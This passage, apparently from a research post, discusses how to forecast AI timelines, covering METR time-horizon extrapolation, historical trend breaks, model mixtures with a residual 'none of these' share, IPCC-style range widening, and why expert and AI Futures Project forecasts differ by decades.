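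A time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one work-year, is 7.4 doublings beyond that of Opus 4.6. At the average pace, AI would reach it in autumn 2029, with a range of about mid-2028 to mid-2032 at one standard error either way. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 gives a range of only 11 months for the same milestone, because it is based on a constant rate from 2023 on and leaves out future shocks.

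The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Results from the two task sets belong in one series. METR has joined them in the same way, though the points then fit a straight line slightly less well.
- Each horizon is exact. In fact, the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans more than three and a half doublings.
- Four uneven gaps can stand in for seven yearly changes. With so few gaps, σ could easily be much higher or lower than one.
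- Shocks to AI progress are as strongly correlated as shocks to the cost of other technologies.
- The rate since 2019 has varied only by chance around a constant average.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, since the two slow periods came first and the two fast ones later. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, horizons grew about threefold a year, the same rate that *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives for the years before 2024. Someone who extended that trend from March 2023 would have predicted a horizon of about an hour and a half in February 2026, but Opus 4.6 had a horizon more than eight times as long. By the basic formula, the miss was about 1.7 standard errors, which is unusual but not extraordinary, so the error range would have been a better guide than the central forecast.

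Applying the formula to AI is also an extrapolation, because AI horizons grew about fourfold a year, faster than any trend in Farmer and Lafond's data. The fastest of those was the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell about 2.3-fold a year. Faster trends also tended to be noisier. If that holds at AI's pace, σ should be closer to 1.6 doublings than to one, and all the errors above would be about 60% larger.

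### Sudden jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked for abrupt breaks in 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate, and another five clearly produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. Nuclear weapons, one of the first cases the project identified, brought a jump worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress, according to Discover.

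These numbers don't show how often trends break. AI Impacts (2019), which ran the project, says it started from about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. People naturally suggested dramatic cases.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them much easier to find in slow trends. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a 2.7-fold improvement equals a century of progress. On a trend that grows fourfold a year, as AI horizons have, even a ten-year jump would be about a millionfold improvement, and there is little historical reason to expect one that large. But a 16-fold jump, only two years' progress on AI's trend, would upset most forecasts, and many of the historical jumps may have been no larger than that in absolute terms.

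### Exponentials that ended

Processor clock speed is a well-known example of a long exponential trend that stopped. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 MHz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004. That is a 760-fold increase, or a doubling about every 2.7 years. If the trend had continued, clock speeds would have reached about 600 GHz by 2024. The fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 GHz.

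Engineers had raised clock speeds by using smaller transistors, which worked at lower voltages and so kept heat under control. When current leaking through the tiny transistors kept engineers from lowering the voltage much further, faster chips became too hot to cool. Nobody could have predicted the date of this limit from 26 years of clock speeds alone, but someone who studied power and heat could anticipate the limit.

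Farmer and Lafond's formula would also have given little warning that clock speed would stop rising. With the noise they found typical for a trend that fast, the forecast misses by about two and a half standard errors. Their method describes trends that wander, and it includes the breaks in their own data, but it assigns a low probability to a trend stopping. Clock speed is a famous example because it stopped rising, so one such miss doesn't discredit the method.

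Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and the number of transistors kept growing. A forecast of total computing power would therefore have been much more accurate than a forecast of clock speed. AI developers may likewise find another source of progress when one runs out, which is a reason to trust trends in broad measures of capability more than trends in any single input.

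Trends can also end for economic reasons. AI Impacts found at least seven jumps in the speed of transatlantic passenger travel, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But since Concorde retired in 2003, airline passengers have crossed more slowly than they could in 1976. Supersonic flight was still possible, but too few people would pay for it.

### Forecasting a ceiling

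A forecaster who expects growth to level off has to estimate where, which is hard to do from early data. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, even when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that the estimates vary widely. So it isn't surprising that AI horizons soon passed the plateau Ge and colleagues had fitted.

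Better methods can forecast well when the technology is known to follow an S-curve. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied how 120 technologies spread, from canals to mobile phones. They based their forecasts on an asymmetric S-curve and what the technologies had in common. The forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead for a technology that had reached only 5% of its final level. Individual forecasts can still be imprecise. Their 90% range for solar energy supply in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread.

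Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to the last step in the argument for transformative AI, from capability to effects on society. But all 120 technologies were mature, so the researchers already knew that each had spread widely and leveled off. An AI that can run a company's research has not started to spread, so there is no data on the first 5% of its adoption to extrapolate from. Wide use also doesn't guarantee a large effect. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, yet AI Impacts found that it caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress.

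### What the comparison leaves out

The hindcasts probably make extrapolation look safer than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose cost in the United States rose two- or threefold, while experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Lafond and colleagues also warn of strong sample bias because their data come from examples that other researchers had chosen to publish.

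Cost is also a more consistent measure than a time horizon. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in every decade, although other products in the data, such as televisions, improved in ways their prices don't capture. The hindcasts are therefore weak evidence about whether a 2,000-hour horizon would mean what forecasters think it means.

None of these technologies speeds up its own development the way AI may now be doing. Computing hardware comes closest, because engineers use computers to design new chips. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and conclude that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over short ones. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, by contrast, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted when forecasting furthest ahead. Their formula treats errors in both directions as equally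 likely, which is hard to defend for a technology that could automate its own research.

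## How to state the uncertainty of an extrapolated forecast

The spread of dates from many runs of a model covers only the uncertainty built into that model. A forecaster also has to account for any doubt about the model's form or the ranges of its inputs.

A forecast's spread can be very wide and still leave out the uncertainty that matters most, as in Bio Anchors. Cotra's 10th percentile was about 2032 and her 75th about 2085. That width came from uncertainty about the compute requirement, while the model used single values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* recommends replacing those values with distributions that change over time.

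The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was 7.3 orders of magnitude away in 2025, and spending and hardware together added about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years, the gap takes about 20 years to close. It takes about 15 years if they halve it every 1.3 years, and about 10 at the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI later measured.

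Distributions help only if they are wide enough. In Hobbhahn's most aggressive version, algorithmic progress halved the compute requirement every 1 to 1.3 years, at most a twofold gain a year. He was right that Cotra's rate was too slow, but a model that sampled from his range would still have missed the true rate.

### Mixing models, and a share for none of them

Better ranges for the inputs can't correct a wrong equation, as the hawkmoth effect shows. To account for errors in the equation, a forecaster needs models with different forms. The usual method is to multiply each model's probability by a weight assigned to that model, then add up the results.

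In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues combined three ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder. Each forecaster chose their own weights for the three methods, and they gave the most weight to coding uplift. Because the methods share the rest of the model, mixing them accounts only for uncertainty about how to set that requirement.

Thompson and Smith object to counting models, so the weights have to be someone's judgement of how likely each model is to be right, and readers need to see those weights.

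Even a good mixture assumes that one of its models is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which is about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Their formula splits the probability of an event in two:

P(event) = P(argument sound) × P(event if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(event if flawed)

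Suppose a physicist calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is wrong, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster in that case, the possible mistake adds a risk of one in ten million. That is a hundred times the physicist's figure, so it accounts for nearly all the risk.

The same approach works for a forecast of dates. In this example with invented numbers, model A extends a trend. In model B, growth levels off when some input runs short, and in model C, AI speeds up its own development. The remaining 20% is the probability that none of the three models is right.

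| | Weight | Chance of the milestone by the chosen date | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | 28 points |
| Model B | 20% | 10% | 2 points |
| Model C | 20% | 95% | 19 points |
| None of these | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Total | 100% | | 53% |

The background estimate is the least certain number here, but it has a limited effect on the total. Lowering it from 20% to 2% reduces the total from 53% to about 49%, and raising it to 60% increases the total to 61%. The weights matter just as much, since moving 20 points of weight from model A to model B lowers the total from 53% to 41%.

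Dropping the last row and scaling up the other weights gives 61%. A forecaster who does this still makes a background estimate, by assuming that if all their models are wrong, the milestone's probability equals the models' weighted average.

The residual share matters most where the models agree. Suppose they give probabilities of 1%, 0% and 3% that the milestone arrives within a year, and the background estimate is 5%. The total is 2%, and half of that comes from the residual. If every model gives 100% for some later date, the forecaster still can't be 90% sure unless the background estimate for that date is at least 50%. The early and late ends of a forecast therefore depend heavily on the background estimate, which most forecasters never write down.

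### Where the background estimate comes from

A background estimate has to use evidence that would still count if the models were wrong, such as how long people have already tried. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n years without success, the chance of success in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). AI research began in 1956, so after 70 years the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

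Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" refine this idea by also considering how often comparable research efforts succeed and how quickly inputs grow. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, they gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2036, compared with 18% for Bio Anchors. Both figures are several years old. The priors also leave out almost everything people know about current AI, which is a serious weakness in a main forecast but acceptable in a fallback.

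Cotra's model included a residual share, the 10% for "none of these is enough", but it covered only the case in which transformative AI needs more compute than the anchors suggest. Cold Takes notes that transformative AI could take much longer than Bio Anchors implies if training data for some crucial tasks is very hard to get, or arrive much sooner if someone finds a better way to design algorithms. Bio Anchors models neither possibility, so a residual share should spread its probability over early dates as well as late ones.

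### Adjusting a model by hand

The AI Futures Project publishes its models' results separately from each forecaster's overall view. In the August update, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

These cuts are equivalent to a residual share. If Halstead gave 20% to the model being wrong, the cuts would imply background estimates of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. (For 2030, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.) Those are reasonable numbers, but Halstead didn't state them, so readers can't tell whether the cut reflects a small doubt about the model combined with a very low background estimate or a larger doubt combined with a higher one.

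Halstead also made adjustments inside the model. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, which could shorten the time from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Halstead therefore capped that time in each run, choosing the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. A quarter of the runs also had a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown delays. These limits are crude, but they give critics numbers to dispute for two things the model omits.

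Hobbhahn handled unmodeled factors less transparently. In his personal forecast, he changed the weights on Cotra's anchors to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown problems, and told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. That distribution may well be sensible, but readers cannot tell how much of it reflects his view of the anchors and how much reflects the other factors.

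Hand adjustments can also make a forecast worse. The project's earlier model, behind *AI 2027*, gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland moved his median to 2030 because the model might contain unknown mistakes, and in August he was glad that he had. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, which must also be able to code, in 2027. If they are right, the model's date was too late and Lifland moved his median in the wrong direction.

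Daniel Kokotajlo instead narrowed the range of his August forecast slightly relative to the model's, because the three methods gave similar dates. He also moved the forecast one month earlier because of how *AI 2027* had scored. Halstead's wider range was easier to defend, given how much the methods have in common.

### What climate scientists did with their models' range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has publicly made this kind of adjustment. Its Fifth Assessment Report, from 2013, projected warming with a large group of climate models. In the highest-emissions scenario, the 5–95% range of the models' results for the late 21st century was 2.6 to 4.8 °C above the level around 2000. The IPCC called warming within that range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, although the models' results taken at face value would imply 90%.

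Thompson and Smith read this as a judgement that the real temperature has about a two-thirds chance of falling inside the models' 90% range. They stress that this is a large correction, because it moves tens of percentage points of probability. The people who made it had worked on the models themselves. In the mixture above, it amounts to giving "none of these" at least a quarter of the weight. If the models are right 74% of the time and the range never holds otherwise, the range holds about 67% of the time (0.74 × 90%).

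An AI forecaster could do the same. Suppose a model gives a 90% range of 5 to 20 years, centered on 10, with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. If the forecaster thinks this range has only a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, the distribution has to be 1.7 times as wide on that scale, and the new 90% range is about 3 to 32 years.

It is harder to say whether 1.7 is the right factor for AI. Climate modelers have dozens of models that rest on well-tested physics and simulate the same quantities under the same scenarios, and they can check them all against the same temperature records. AI forecasters have a handful of models, several built by the same few people, which use different inputs to predict when different milestones will be reached. Nobody can compare these models the way climate models are compared until their makers agree on a milestone and run them from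 the same starting data.

There is some rough evidence about how large the correction should be. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts for other technologies, typical errors were about 1.4 times as large as their basic formula predicts. When the same team at the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its dates for full coding automation moved by three to five years. These results suggest that AI forecasters should widen their ranges substantially, but they don't establish by how much. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of the AI companies test influential models as thoroughly as researchers test climate models, which would eventually provide a better basis for estimating the correction.

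Until then, a rough correction is better than none. Reporting the model's range unchanged amounts to using a correction factor of one, which has less evidence behind it than any of the other factors.

### Forecasts without a single probability

Some philosophers think that even a well-built mixture is too precise. If the evidence doesn't favor a background estimate of 20% over 2% or 60%, a forecaster can report a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single one. In the worked example, the range would be 49 to 61%, or wider if the weights are also in doubt.

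Whether this range matters depends on the decision. Suppose preparing for the milestone would prevent a loss of 100 if it arrives by the chosen date. Preparation is worthwhile at every probability in the range if it costs 40, and at none if it costs 70. The range leaves the question open only if preparation costs between 49 and 61, and a planner then needs another rule to choose.

A simpler option is to attach a confidence rating, as the IPCC often does. Its ratings run from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A rating can distinguish two forecasters who both say 50% by 2035, one because of a well-tested model and the other because they have no idea. Readers can infer from "low confidence" that new evidence could move the number a lot, but they learn little about which way or how far, so the rating works best with an example of what would move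 it.

Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav, philosophers who study climate models, argue that such models often can't support probabilities and should be used to work out what is possible. On this view, a simulation in which AI automates research in 2027 shows at most that this outcome is consistent with what we know, however many simulations agree. This is a fair description of what many models of AI progress can support, but it gives planners little guidance, because they have to prepare for some possibilities more than others.

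Another approach is to look for a policy that does acceptably well in every plausible case, instead of trying to settle the probabilities. Researchers call this robust satisficing. The scores in this table are invented, and a planner considers anything below 50 unacceptable.

| Policy | AI arrives in 2 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency program | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Wait for more evidence | 0 | 50 | 90 |
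| Build capacity now and expand it if warning signs appear | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The emergency program has the best average (67, against 54 for building capacity) for someone who gives the three dates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but waiting has the best average if those probabilities are reversed. Building capacity is the only option that is acceptable at every date.

Sarma and colleagues recommend policies of this third kind, with triggers for reassessment that anyone can observe, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasts that depend on a choice, such as how the timeline would change under a given policy. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether any particular action would change that chance.

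In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) applies a similar test to plans for superintelligence. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

*Tough Enough?* (2022), by Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, discusses two problems with robust satisficing. It may implicitly rely on probabilities, and it isn't obvious why anyone should settle for a good enough option instead of choosing the most robust one. The table shows the first problem. If the planner removes the two-year column as implausible, waiting becomes acceptable too, so deciding which cases to include settles much of what probabilities would have settled.

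### Doubt in both directions

The main practical objection to these methods depends on the same loophole. An official who would prefer to do nothing can call the models unreliable, point to a wide range and wait. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", arguing from "we can't be sure the model is right" to "we can carry on as if nothing will happen". But a forecast might be wrong without that being a reason to think AI will come later than predicted.

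In the mixture, doubt about a model moves the forecast toward the background estimate, whether that raises or lowers it. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the background estimate is 20%, a model probability of 95% becomes a forecast of 80%, while a model probability of 10% becomes 12%. Someone in 2020 who doubted Bio Anchors should therefore have given more probability to the 2020s than Cotra did. Cotra's model underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, which was a reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

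The symmetry weakens when a forecast is already very early. When restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, the AI Futures Model had a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. If the model is wrong, the true date could be a few months earlier at most, but it could be decades later. So Alexander's argument was a good reply to people who dismissed Bio Anchors, but it is a much weaker defense of a 2027 forecast. By the same argument, though, doubts about that forecast are still not evidence that the 2030s are safe.

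### Why current forecasts are 20 years apart

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts on its panel and 2047 for the superforecasters, but these forecasts answer a different question.

The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists gave the year in which they expected most of the panel to agree that such a system exists, assuming it happens before 2100.

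That assumption hides part of the disagreement. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of holding and, if it holds, put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so without the assumption the median date would be around 2057.

Automating AI research may be easier than automating every office job, but that difference explains very little of the 23-year gap. The AI Futures forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance before 2028 to AI that can automate all white-collar work at the level of top experts, which is a higher standard of ability than the panel's. They therefore put the broader milestone only about a year after the narrower one.

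The rest of the panel's wording may explain more, because it requires a system to be on sale, be cheap enough and convince most of the panel. The same survey included a question closer to transformative AI, about AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Experts gave an average of 35% to level 9 or higher. On the AGI question, their overall chance doesn't reach 35% until about 2047. This suggests that the wording makes the forecast roughly seven years later, though the comparison is loose because it compares averages with medians.

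The forecasts also differ in date and conditions. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Between August and November, that assessment helped bring even Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman researcher forward by one to two years. The AI Futures forecasts, unlike the panel's, also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Nobody has measured the effect of that assumption, but it would have to be very large to explain the remaining gap of a decade or more.

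Most of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how progress works. The panel's forecasts for time horizons show this most clearly. When the survey began, the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means a doubling about every seven months, but gave even odds that eight hours would take until 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so each would take two and a half to three years. Medians from separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but these experts evidently expected the trend to slow sharply, while the AI Futures Model projects that it will speed up.

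The panel's short-range record is a reason to give less weight to the slowdown it forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a test of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the score is noisy because the test had only 15 problems, of which it solved five. Still, people who underestimate test scores could be right that offices, laws and customers change slowly.

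Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, separates two parts of the dispute, one of which is how much AI speeds up research today. In the model Tadepalli uses, making each researcher seven times as fast raises the overall pace of progress about 1.6-fold. But Tadepalli calculates that a company with such a speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to avoid going back from the best AI to the older GPT-5.2. Their answers imply that each researcher is about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 10 to 12% faster. These figures understate AI's total effect because the comparison was with an older model rather than with no AI. This part of the dispute is about a parameter, and better surveys and experiments could narrow it within months.

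The other part is the step from an AI that can do AI research to one that beats experts in every field. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more research of the same kind. Skeptics expect it to depend on collecting data about work outside AI companies, which faster research wouldn't speed up much. As Tadepalli notes, METR's assessment provides no evidence on this question. This structural disagreement also affects how much of the gap comes from definitions. The choice between the two milestones matters little if the AI Futures forecasters are right about this step, but the milestones could be decades apart if the skeptics are right.

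The AI Futures forecasters' methods all assume that recent progress continues or speeds up, so combining any number of them would leave out the slowdown that the panel expects. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data, sometimes in the same organization, reach very different conclusions. A reader who sees only one group's range can't tell how much it depends on who made it.

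### What a forecast should disclose

1. The exact question. This includes whether the milestone is reached when the AI first exists, when it goes on sale or when people agree that it exists. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that panelists probably misread an earlier question because it was long and complicated. The institute then corrected how it described that question, though it maintained that its main findings were unaffected.
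2. The conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown or arrival before 2100, and the probability that each one holds.
3. The model's own result next to the forecaster's overall view, with a reason and a size for every adjustment.
4. The weight on each model, and which assumptions all the models share.
5. The share for "none of these models is right", with the background estimate and where it came from.
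6. At least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, since forecasters with similar medians can differ by decades at the late end.
7. A result expected within the next year that would change the forecast, and by roughly how much.
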